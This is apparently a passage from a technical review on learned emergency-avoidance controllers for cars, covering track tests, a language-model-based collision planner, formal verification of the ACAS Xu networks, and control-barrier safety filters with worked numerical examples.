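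## Test-track experiments with learned emergency manoeuvres

A real car's tyres slide, its steering responds late and its sensors misplace the people they detect. A test track exposes a policy to these errors without endangering anyone, because researchers can use dummies, inflatable cars and small-scale models. Many research projects never reach a test track. Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Drifting in the Future*, note that most published work on learned controllers for drifting cars has not moved beyond simulation.

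### Tyres, delays and sensor errors

A tyre produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. As Ilie, Cabral and Givigi explain in *Race to Recovery* (2026), the force first grows in proportion to the angle, then peaks near the limit of friction and falls as the tyre begins to slide. Engineers call this sliding state saturation, and in it, steering harder reduces the turning force. Braking and steering share the same grip. If a tyre can produce 10 units of force and braking takes 8, 6 are left for steering, because the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle (8² + 6² = 10²).

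Delay makes a sliding car harder to control. Werner and colleagues measured it on a production Mercedes-AMG, where the steering lagged behind its commands by an average of 140 milliseconds and the engine's torque by 280. At 15 m/s, a car travels 2.1 metres in 140 milliseconds. In their simulations, a delay of more than 95 milliseconds made a drifting car swing violently from side to side. Their controller, which is not learned, compensates by predicting the car's state 170 milliseconds ahead and choosing commands for that state.

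Friction varies along a road, and a policy trained at a single value may fail at another, so designers often vary the friction at random during training. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), more variation slowed laps but kept the vehicle on the track better, while too much variation in all the vehicle's parameters worsened overall performance. Similarly, an emergency policy that allows for ice will leave some of the grip on a dry road unused unless it can sense how much grip it has.

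A policy trained in simulation can work on a real vehicle but behave differently there. The policy in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) held a drift on a physical vehicle without further training. In simulation, it spun the right wheels faster than the left, but on the same track layout the real vehicle spun the left wheels faster and drifted at a smaller angle.

Sensor errors matter most for people who have just come into view. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Adding noise like that of their car's sensors raised the network's error in predictions 1.1 seconds ahead by 461%. The error of a version trained on noisy data rose by only 65%, but this version was less accurate than the first on clean data at short and medium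 range.

### A swerve on a slippery track

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a learned policy from recorded driving to simulation and then to a full-size car. At Tsinghua University, five professional drivers made more than 300 runs at a stationary obstacle on a straight road, at varying speeds and distances. Mirroring and shifting the recordings gave about 4.4 million samples. About 35% of the recorded paths ended in a collision, which is useful because a network can't learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states from successful runs alone.

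The researchers gave each moment a danger score *h*. It combines the car's distance from the obstacle with how close the car is to losing stability, and it is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or becomes unstable. A network then learned *V*, the highest value *h* will reach if the car is driven well from that moment on. States where *V* is zero or less form the learned safe set, the reverse of the sign convention in the theory section. Training repeatedly moves the estimate for state *x* towards

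*y* = (1 − γ)*h*(*x*) + γ max{*h*(*x*), *V*(*x*′)}

where *x*′ is the next recorded state and γ is 0.99. This carries danger backwards in time. Suppose the car is well clear of the obstacle, with *h* = −1, but the next state has *V* = 0.5. The target is then 0.485, so the network learns that the present state is already unsafe. A second step weights the safer recorded actions four times as heavily as the riskier ones, so that *V* reflects what a good driver could still achieve.

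The theory behind this method assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step, but the training formula uses only the next state in the recordings. A patch of ice that none of the drivers hit has no effect on *V*. The network also does not take friction as an input, so it gives the same state the same value on snow and on dry asphalt. The method therefore estimates the safe set for this car on this kind of surface, without the guarantee that an exact calculation would give.

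Jiang and colleagues used the estimate as the measure of risk to be limited in constrained training. This measure is zero inside the safe set and rises to 1 outside it. The policy controls only the steering, while a separate controller is designed to hold the speed constant. In simulation, the team compared the full method with two variants, one that replaced *V* with the present danger score *h* and one that used a simpler rule for adjusting the weight given to risk. All three avoided the obstacle in every run. The full method also returned to its lane and reached a point beyond the obstacle every time, without leaving the road or turning too far. The variant without *V* did so in 70% of runs, and the one with the simpler rule in 90%.

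The stricter measure is more useful, because a car that avoids an obstacle and then leaves the road may hit someone there. But the evidence for ranking the methods is weak. The averages cover ten random seeds, and if each seed represents one run, two equally good methods would differ by chance by as much as 10 successes to 7 about one time in five.

The researchers then tested the full method in a Changan Deepal SL03, the same model of car that had supplied the data. The car approached at about 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a track with a friction coefficient of about 0.3. With that grip, a car can brake at only 2.9 m/s² and needs 38 metres to stop. If it starts 40 metres from the obstacle's centre, as the simulated layout suggests, it has about 35 metres of clear road, so braking alone would not quite prevent a collision. The car could move 3 metres sideways in as little as 21 metres of road. The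 baseline planned a path around the obstacle and followed it with model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best commands for the next few moments.

| Track measurement | Learned policy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yaw rate (how fast the car's body rotates) | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |
| Average steering rate | 5.14°/s | 9.10°/s |

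With this much grip, a car travelling at 15 m/s can change its direction of travel by only about 11 degrees a second. A car that rotates much faster than that is starting to spin, so the baseline's 32.1 degrees a second is a serious loss of stability. Both cars missed the obstacle, and the learned policy's smallest clearance was only about a tenth larger, so its main advantage was stability during and after the swerve. The researchers had switched off electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent this kind of rotation. With it on, as in an ordinary car, the difference in stability might have been smaller.

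Jiang and colleagues show a single comparison, so readers cannot tell how much the results vary from run to run. The obstacle never moved, there was no other traffic, and they had made the surface as uniform as they could. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that a policy trained this way can steer a real car smoothly around one obstacle in conditions close to its training data. The researchers list moving obstacles, uneven grip and unfamiliar manoeuvres as future work.

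### Policies that learned by racing

Race cars operate near the limit of grip all the time, so racing could provide practice that ordinary driving does not. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to overtake 15 race cars. They trained a second version to avoid oncoming cars by driving it against the traffic. They tested both physically, but the car was one-tenth of full size and travelled at 1 m/s.

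An obstacle car approached from the left, the right or straight ahead, in ten trials per direction. In the head-on trials, the policy trained against traffic avoided the other car 6 times, the ordinary overtaking policy 3 times and a model-predictive baseline once. When the car came from either side, both learned policies did better than the baseline by only one trial in ten.

The researchers attribute the baseline's head-on failures to slow computation, since it took 13.2 milliseconds to choose each command, compared with 0.2 for the learned policy. But if both cars were moving at 1 m/s, the gap between them would shrink by less than 3 centimetres in 13 milliseconds. The failures may have more to do with the baseline looking only ten steps ahead. The tests also probably never reached the limit of tyre grip, which was the reason for using racing. At 1 m/s, even a turn with a radius of half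 a metre needs a sideways acceleration of only 2 m/s².

Ilie and colleagues also used a one-tenth-scale car to test a racing policy when the tyres were saturated. The policy first learned to race by drifting, then trained further on recovering from a slide. To prepare it for the real car, they measured the car's physical properties, modelled the delay in its controls and randomly varied the simulated conditions. In 179 physical runs from three out-of-control starting states, the policy recovered more often than a conventional path-following controller. It recovered half the time from a hard state where the conventional controller always failed.

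This is better evidence that racing teaches a policy to handle sliding tyres, but the car was only trying to return to a straight path and had no obstacle to avoid. The work also leaves out perception by assuming that the controller knows the car's position and motion. Ilie and colleagues found only one earlier recovery method that had been tested on a real vehicle. In that test, the car made a drifting U-turn in front of an obstacle, but computing the trajectory took so long that its researchers had planned it in advance.

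### What steering adds to braking

Steering becomes more useful than braking at higher speeds, as long as there is clear space to the side, because the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. In the simulations in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), strategies that included steering avoided 81% of collisions. Emergency stops avoided 45%, and none above about 56 km/h. But with one second of warning and a friction coefficient below 0.3, no manoeuvre avoided the collision at any speed.

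Tolksdorf and colleagues tested steering on a full-size car in SAFE-UP, an EU-funded project on road safety. Only the pedestrian predictor in their system is learned. When it predicts a collision, conventional software generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest expected harm. The car has to stay in its lane while steering and must not rotate so fast that a human driver could not take back control.

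In the main tests, the car drove at 50 km/h while a pedestrian dummy crossed at 1.67 m/s from behind an obstruction. The researchers moved the obstruction to control how late the dummy came into view. When the dummy appeared early enough for braking to work, the car avoided it by braking in 64.7% of runs. When it appeared too late for braking, the car avoided it by steering in 88.2% of runs. The two rates come from different layouts, so they do not show that steering works better than braking. They are also imprecise, since they would fit 11 and 15 successes out of 17 runs.

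A swerve within the lane can work because the researchers had aimed the dummy at the car's front right corner. If the car moves one metre to the left, the dummy needs another 0.6 seconds to reach it, and in that time the car travels 8.3 metres, more than its own length. The same swerve would be less effective for a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, where braking was usually the better choice in the project's simulations.

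The system also reacted unnecessarily in half the runs where the dummy would have passed just in front of the car without contact. Tolksdorf and colleagues accept this as a consequence of caution. On the road, a needless swerve or emergency stop could endanger a cyclist alongside or cause a rear-end crash, so the risk depends on who else is nearby.

In separate tests, the car could use only braking or only steering in an emergency. Braking avoided more collisions when the obstruction was 2 metres from the lane or absent, and steering avoided more when it was 1.5 metres away. At 1 metre, only one steering run avoided the dummy. When braking failed to prevent a collision, it always reduced the impact speed. When steering failed, the dummy always hit the side of the car instead of the front.

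Side impacts may be less harmful than frontal ones. In the accident records that Tolksdorf and colleagues cite, pedestrians who hit the side of a car one metre behind the front were about half as likely to be killed or seriously injured as those hit by the front. They also suggest that a real person would be less likely than a dummy on a moving platform to keep moving into the side of a car. But a car that steers without braking keeps most of its speed, and these tests did not measure whether a fast side impact is less harmful than a slower frontal one.

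The system's severity formula gives an answer to that question by multiplying the impact energy by a weight for the part of the car that makes contact. If designers gave a side impact half the weight of a frontal one, a side impact at 50 km/h would score about the same as a frontal impact at 35 km/h. Assuming contact was certain either way, a planner with those weights would brake if it could slow the car below 35 km/h before impact, and steer otherwise.

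### A language model with answers prepared in advance

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed SACA, a system that can choose a manoeuvre it predicts will end in a collision. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, further trained on questions and answers drawn from more than 50 collision cases. Other software describes the scene to the model in text, including the danger from each obstacle and whether nearby vehicles seem about to brake or change lanes. The model then picks from a list of braking and steering manoeuvres, or recommends no action. The list includes a controlled slide that stops the car at right angles to its original direction.

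SACA starts 5.5 seconds before a predicted collision to allow for the language model's delay. It forecasts three ways the scene might look when the car has to act and compares each with stored cases. If a stored case is more than 90% similar, SACA reuses its manoeuvre. If the similarity is between 70% and 90%, it first applies a rule-based safety check. Below 70%, it queries the language model. At 1.3 seconds before the collision, SACA compares the actual scene with its forecasts. If one matches, the car carries out the prepared manoeuvre. Otherwise, it falls back on rule-based emergency braking or steering.

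This leaves the language model 4.2 seconds to answer. In the track tests, its average response took 5.7 seconds at an intersection and 5.3 seconds on a one-way road, and the fastest took 3.7 and 3.5 seconds. Zhao and colleagues counted only the runs in which the answer arrived in time, so the results measure the quality of timely answers, but not how well the complete system performs when many answers arrive late and the car uses its fallback. A faster model could solve this problem, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the car reached it over the internet. It would not help if a child ran out from between parked cars, because the car would not have 5.5 seconds of warning.

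At the intersection, a stationary vehicle stood in for a truck, which the software treated as approaching from the left at 7.5 m/s. A pedestrian was also crossing from the left. SACA predicted that braking would not prevent a collision, and it ruled out swerving left because of the pedestrian. It chose to slide the car round to the right so that the truck would hit the energy-absorbing rear instead of the cabin, and the real car carried out the slide.

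No real truck hit the car, so the researchers calculated the collision loss. They multiplied the energy of the simulated impact by an injury rate of 0.41 for side impacts, 0.35 for frontal impacts and 0.21 for rear impacts. By this measure, turning a side impact into a rear impact of equal energy cuts the loss by almost half.

At the intersection, the average loss was 0.54 with SACA, 1.85 without the extra training and 2.36 for a policy that imitated expert drivers. Removing the information about risks and intentions raised SACA's loss only slightly, to 0.61, but raised the penalty for unnecessary manoeuvres from 0.05 to 0.39. On this penalty scale, a needless swerve or stop scores 0.5 and a needless slide scores 1. On the one-way road, SACA braked and stopped the car in time, with an average loss of 0.07. Each result comes from only about ten runs per condition.

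### Avoiding an obstacle and choosing a harm

Most of these tests measured whether a car could avoid an obstacle, not how it would choose among harms if a collision was unavoidable. Jiang and colleagues' policy faced a single obstacle, and its training gave every collision the same penalty. Sivashangaran and colleagues did not penalise collisions directly, but a crash ended the training run and cut off further reward, whatever the car had hit. Neither policy was therefore trained to prefer a less harmful crash.

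The SAFE-UP system can rank harms through the weights in its severity formula. But Tolksdorf and colleagues had switched off its decision logic and allowed only one kind of manoeuvre when they studied the collisions the car failed to avoid. Those runs show what happens when braking or steering does not prevent a collision, but not which of the two the car would have chosen.

SACA's intersection test examined an easy choice among harmful options. The slide protected both the pedestrian and the people in the car, so the system did not have to put one person's safety ahead of another's. The loss formula also has no injury rate for hitting a pedestrian and does not count the people in the truck. A good score is therefore useful evidence that the car reduced the expected harm to its own occupants, but it does not measure how well the system handles the hardest part of the decision, weighing their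 safety against other people's.

Researchers have trained a policy directly on injury severity, but only in simulation. In *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019), the training covered inevitable collisions, and letting the car steer as well as brake improved the outcome by up to 60% in some cases. None of the track tests made a learned policy choose between harming one person and harming another.

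To test whether a car's choice matches the ranking its designers specified, researchers could place different numbers of soft dummies on the two sides of an obstacle that is too close for the car to stop. Swapping the two groups would reveal whether the policy favours one direction, as Mbrice and colleagues' policy did.

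## Proofs and safety filters for learned controllers

A proof about a neural network shows that for every input *x* in a region *X*, the network's output N(*x*) has a property *P*. Unlike a track test or a simulation, it covers inputs that nobody has tried. For example, the region might be all encounters in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and the property might be that the network does not report the way as clear.

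Verification software usually searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property. If it finds one, the claim is false and engineers have a specific case to examine. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the claim. If it runs out of time first, it has neither proved nor disproved the claim.

### How software can check infinitely many inputs

Suppose a network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, *x*) and h₂ = max(0, −*x*). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the claim is that y never exceeds 1. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges gives a quick bound on y of 0 to 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. Verification software therefore splits the problem at *x* = 0. When *x* is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 1. When *x* is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals h₂, which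 is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

Many networks use units of this kind, called ReLUs. Each one can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It lets units break the max(0, ·) rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs have failed. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

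### Collision avoidance as a table of scores

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's family of collision avoidance systems. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how ACAS Xu chooses its horizontal advice. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn either way at 3 degrees a second. The choice depends on the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A table holds a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of these seven values.

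The designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process and calculate the scores by dynamic programming. This method works backwards from the end of an encounter. In its standard form, the score of advisory *a* in state *s* is

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max over *a*′ of Q(*s*′, *a*′)

where R is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a collision and slightly negative for an alert, and *s*′ is a state that might follow. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 points and a turn advisory costs 1. If flying straight on carries a 0.05% chance of collision, its expected cost is 0.5, so the system stays silent. If flying on carries a 1% chance and turning would cut it to 0.2%, the costs are 10 and 3, so the system advises a turn.

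Such a table gives an answer in every state. Even if every advisory will probably end in a collision, one has the best score, so the table already ranks harmful options. But it ranks them only by the chance of collision and the nuisance of alerts, not by how many people are on board or on the ground below. When several aircraft approach at once, the system can add up the scores for each aircraft or consider only the most dangerous one. This resembles the choice between total harm and the worst-off person in the case of the two cyclists.

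### Compressing the table into networks

Even after the designers thinned it out, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, while older aircraft computers could hold about 120 megabytes. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce it. Ordinary training minimises the average error in the scores, but small errors can still reverse the order of two advisories with close scores. A network trained this way reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. The researchers raised this to 90–94% by increasing the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high.

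That network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. The researchers replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has about 11,000 parameters.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks raised the probability of a near mid-air collision from the table's 1.472 in 10,000 to 1.846, an increase of a quarter. After two changes to the training data, the networks' figure fell to 1.451. If all encounters count equally, that is 1,451 near collisions against the table's 1,472, a difference that chance could easily explain. The final networks reversed the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

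### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on an early prototype of the 45 networks. Some properties applied to nearly all the networks and some to only one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5.

One refutation exposed a real fault. When the previous advisory was a weak left turn and the aircraft were well separated vertically, the network should have continued that turn or reported clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The network's output there disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The other 35 refutations were of a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged these results acceptable because the networks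 strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The property was wrong in those cases, and engineers might not have noticed without the counterexamples.

A proved property can also guarantee less safety than it seems to. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested never report clear of conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead of the drone and approaching it. The proof covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet a second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. At those speeds they close the gap in less than a second, and even a strong turn, started at once, would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that each network gives a warning, but not that the warning comes early enough or advises the better turn.

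Proofs about single outputs also do not establish that a series of them is safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks and the aircraft's motion together, working backwards from unsafe states, and finds the prototype unsafe. This does not contradict the Reluplex results, because each advisory can satisfy its property while the whole sequence leads to a collision.

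Researchers have proved a theorem about complete encounters for the piloted version of ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) states that if an encounter starts in a region where the current advisory is safe, no sequence of permitted advisories, accelerations and movements leads to a collision. The proof relies on assumptions, including some about the pilot's reaction time. It does not show what to do if an encounter starts outside the safe region, where there may be no advisory that is good enough.

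### How far verification has come

Verification has become much faster since 2017, when some of the ACAS Xu checks took days or never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 checks in the contest's version of the problem, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The leading programs combine bounds with case splits, as in the small example above, and use graphics processors to handle many cases in parallel. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second overall, built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Eleven teams took part in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight the year before.

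| Task in the 2026 contest | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Checks settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Learned safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Power flow in electricity grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 of 194 |
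| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The best program settled every check on networks with up to 37 million parameters, so size is not the only limit. Image networks are harder partly because thousands of pixels can vary at once, which leaves more units that could be either active or inactive. The 80% for image classification understates what the programs can do, because the organisers of that task had removed the easy cases. But the checks in that task are also modest, covering only whether small changes to the pixels of one picture can change its label. In another vision task, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

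The networks in many modern driving systems are far larger than an ACAS Xu network. The smallest language model in Takemoto's study of moral judgements has about 20,000 times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network. The contest includes vision transformers, a type of image network common in modern driving systems, but their designers shrank them to fewer than 80,000 parameters so that they could be verified.

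The claim to be proved is also hard to state formally when a controller relies on a camera. Engineers can write "another aircraft within 1,800 feet" as an inequality, but nobody can define "a child stepping out from between parked cars" as a range of pixel values. One task in the contest works around this with a second network that generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier then checks whether the distance estimated from the image matches the chosen one. The two leading programs settled 20 of the 21 checks and found the claim false in 12. These proofs cover only images that the second network can generate.

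The verifiers can be wrong too. In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 programs returned at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also change the answer when an output lies very close to the limit. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, Reluplex did not guarantee correct results. Some verifiers now produce proofs that separate software can check, and the contest's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

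### Filters that check each action

Engineers can prove properties of a small safety filter that checks a larger policy's actions, and leave the policy itself unverified. The simplest such filter is a shield. Its designers describe the system as a finite set of states and calculate in advance which actions in each state keep the system out of danger, whatever its surroundings do. During operation, the shield blocks every other action. Shields suit a short list of choices, such as five advisories, better than continuous braking and steering.

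A predictive filter runs its calculations while the system is operating. In each cycle, it searches for a short plan that begins with the policy's proposed action and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise, it carries out the next step of the last safe plan it found. The navigation program PassAvoid similarly always keeps a braking plan ready.

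A control barrier function is a formula *h*(*x*) that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows an action *u* only if

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + κ*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes when the system takes action *u*. The functions *f* and *g* describe how the system moves, and κ is a positive constant. The inequality allows *h* to fall, but only in proportion to its current value, so it cannot drop below zero. The filter picks the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. An action that already satisfies the inequality passes through unchanged, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains.

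A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at up to 7 m/s² without delay needs 7.1 metres to stop. Let *h* be the distance to a stationary obstacle minus the car's stopping distance, and let κ be 1 per second. When the car brakes at rate *a*, *h* changes at −10 × (1 − *a*/7) metres a second. The inequality then requires *a* to be at least 7 × (1 − *h*/10). If the obstacle is 12.1 metres away, *h* is 5 and the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. The filter would overrule a policy that proposed no braking but allow one that proposed 4 m/s².

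### When the car ahead stops too hard

On a road, a filter also has to allow for what other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced a set of mathematical driving rules for this purpose, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper starts from the example of a car boxed in by traffic, which cannot ensure that nobody will hit it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the car will not cause a crash, rather than that it will never be in one. The paper presents the rules as a formal version of the duty of care.

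The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), the formula is equivalent to

d = vᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (vᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − v_f²/(2*B*)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than *a* while it reacts and then brakes at *b* or harder, and that the front car brakes no harder than *B*.

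As an illustration, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car may travel up to 10.25 metres while it reacts and another 44.1 while it brakes, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 29.35 metres. The table shows what happens at exactly that gap in the formula's worst case for the rear car.

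| How the front car stops | Its stopping distance | Result for the rear car |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s², as assumed | 25 m | Stops just in time |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 20 m | Hits it at 25 km/h |
| Runs into a lorry | 5 m | Hits it at 51 km/h |

The rear car could do better if it didn't accelerate while reacting and then braked at 8 m/s². It would avoid the front car in the second case and hit it at about 12 km/h in the third. But braking that hard might cause another car to hit it from behind. The designers could instead assume from the start that the front car might stop instantly, but the minimum gap would then be over 54 metres. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

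When the gap is too short, RSS requires a predefined manoeuvre called the "proper response", which *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes in a formal verification of the rules. In this case, the rear car must brake. It kept its distance and braked as required, so it would not be responsible for the crash under RSS. But the basic distance rule does not compare the harm of hitting the front car with that of steering into the next lane.

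### When no action passes the filter

Suppose a child runs out 5.1 metres ahead of the car while it is travelling at 10 m/s. The car's stopping distance is 7.1 metres, so *h* is −2 and the inequality requires braking at 8.4 m/s². The brakes can provide only 7 m/s², so no action satisfies the inequality, and engineers call the filter's problem infeasible. A shield would also have no permitted action, and a predictive filter's last safe plan would be out of date because it was made before the child appeared.

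*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to conflicts between the safety rules and the limits of actuators such as brakes and motors. For linear systems, it derives tests that engineers can run in advance to certify a region where an allowed action always exists. The emergency with the child falls outside any such region because the car was already too close when she appeared.

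Without further instructions, an infeasible filter returns no action at all. The usual remedy is to add a slack variable δ, which measures how far an action falls short of the inequality. As *V-OCBF* (2025) writes it, the filter minimises

|*u* − *u*ₚ|² + λδ²

subject to the same inequality with δ added to its left side. Here *u*ₚ is the policy's proposal and λ is the weight on violations. The problem now always has a solution, but the weight can change what the car does. If the policy proposes no braking, the example gives these results.

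| Distance to obstacle | Braking needed to pass | Filter's braking when λ = 1 | Filter's braking when λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 m | 3.5 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 3.48 m/s² |
| 5.1 m | 8.4 m/s² (impossible) | 5.6 m/s² | 7 m/s² |

With a low weight, the filter would leave a fifth of the braking unused with a child in front of the car, because it is also designed to stay close to the policy's proposal. If the car kept braking at 5.6 m/s², it would hit her at about 23 km/h, compared with 19 km/h under full braking.

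The first row also shows the filter choosing a small violation even though the car could have satisfied the inequality. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that a squared penalty generally has this effect at any finite weight, so a positive slack does not show that every action was unsafe. Making the penalty proportional to δ instead of δ² avoids this if the weight is high enough, at least 4.9 in this example.

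Software that switches to ranking harms when the safety filter fails must first confirm that no allowed action exists. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, point out that general-purpose solvers don't directly distinguish an impossible problem from a failed calculation. For filters with one linear safety inequality and fixed limits on each input, they give an exact test that takes a bounded number of steps. The test certifies an action as allowed, certifies the problem as impossible, or leaves the case unresolved because of rounding. For the braking car, the test reduces to checking whether full braking satisfies the inequality.

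Even a certified failure does not prove that a collision is inevitable. The function *h* in the example considers only braking, so the car might still be able to steer around the child. Infeasibility, like the failure of every sampled plan, therefore does not prove that the car faces a dilemma.

### Why the guarantee lapses

A barrier function guarantees that a system stays in the safe set if it starts there and every action satisfies the inequality. Both conditions fail when the child appears. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) makes the same point about slack, which ensures that the filter returns an action but not that the action is safe.

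A weaker guarantee can still hold if the slack stays small. If the system starts in the safe set and δ never exceeds some limit, *h* cannot fall below minus that limit divided by κ. With κ = 1 per second and slack of at most 0.02 metres a second, the car's predicted stopping point would be no more than 2 centimetres past the front of the obstacle. *Power System CBFs* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for electricity grids. Its theorem excludes grids that are already outside the safe set when the filter starts, and the paper treats their recovery as a separate problem. *V-OCBF* reports slack close to zero throughout its experiments, which is encouraging for ordinary operation but provides little evidence about emergencies that begin outside the safe set.

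A filter that minimises slack, the amount by which constraints are violated, does not always choose the least harmful action. Suppose a car can clear a pedestrian on its left only by moving at least 2 metres to the right, and can clear a cyclist on its right only by not moving right at all. A filter that minimises the sum of the squared slacks would move the car 1 metre, because two violations of 1 metre score 2 while a single violation of 2 metres scores 4. The car might then hit both people, although moving 2 metres would have spared the pedestrian and staying put would have spared the cyclist. Giving the pedestrian ten times the weight would move the car 1.8 metres, which is still too little to clear the pedestrian.

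Designers can avoid this by ranking the inequalities in a strict order, as a rulebook does. They can also have the system compare predicted harms when no action satisfies every inequality, as Wang and colleagues' hybrid braking rule does. Either way, designers have to rank the harms, because the barrier function measures only how far the system is from the edge of the safe set.

### Proofs and their assumptions

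One objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only a model of the world and the property somebody chose to state. Two examples support this. Researchers proved many properties of the ACAS Xu prototype's separate networks, but others later found the prototype unsafe as a whole. In the RSS example, a guaranteed stop becomes a 25 km/h crash if the front car brakes 2 m/s² harder than assumed.

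Hasuo (2022) argues in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that such rules are valuable because they break safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check. The assumption that front cars brake at no more than 8 m/s² is a number in a formula, so engineers can compare it with brake tests and recorded traffic, and investigators can determine after a crash whether it held. A simulator contains similar assumptions about other drivers, but they may be spread through its code and data, where they are harder to find.

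This reply is convincing for braking limits and reaction times but much less so for perception. The barrier function in the example uses the distance to the child, so if the detector misses her, the filter treats the road as clear and lets the car continue. Checking the assumption that the detector will see her requires measuring how often it misses children who have just come into view, and recordings contain few such children. The assumption that the car starts in a safe state is easier to check, but it is false when no safe option exists.

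Proofs could still cover a choice among harms if the property being proved concerned the choice itself. For example, to check compliance with the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, engineers could give two copies of a planner the same emergency, changing only one person's age, and use a verifier to prove that both always choose the same manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues also used paired copies, to test whether small input changes alter a network's output, but they succeeded only on small networks. The question format that the verification contest introduced in 2026 can express such comparisons. However, the age check would work only if the planner received age as an input separate from size and movement.

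## Recognising unfamiliar situations and falling back to a backup plan

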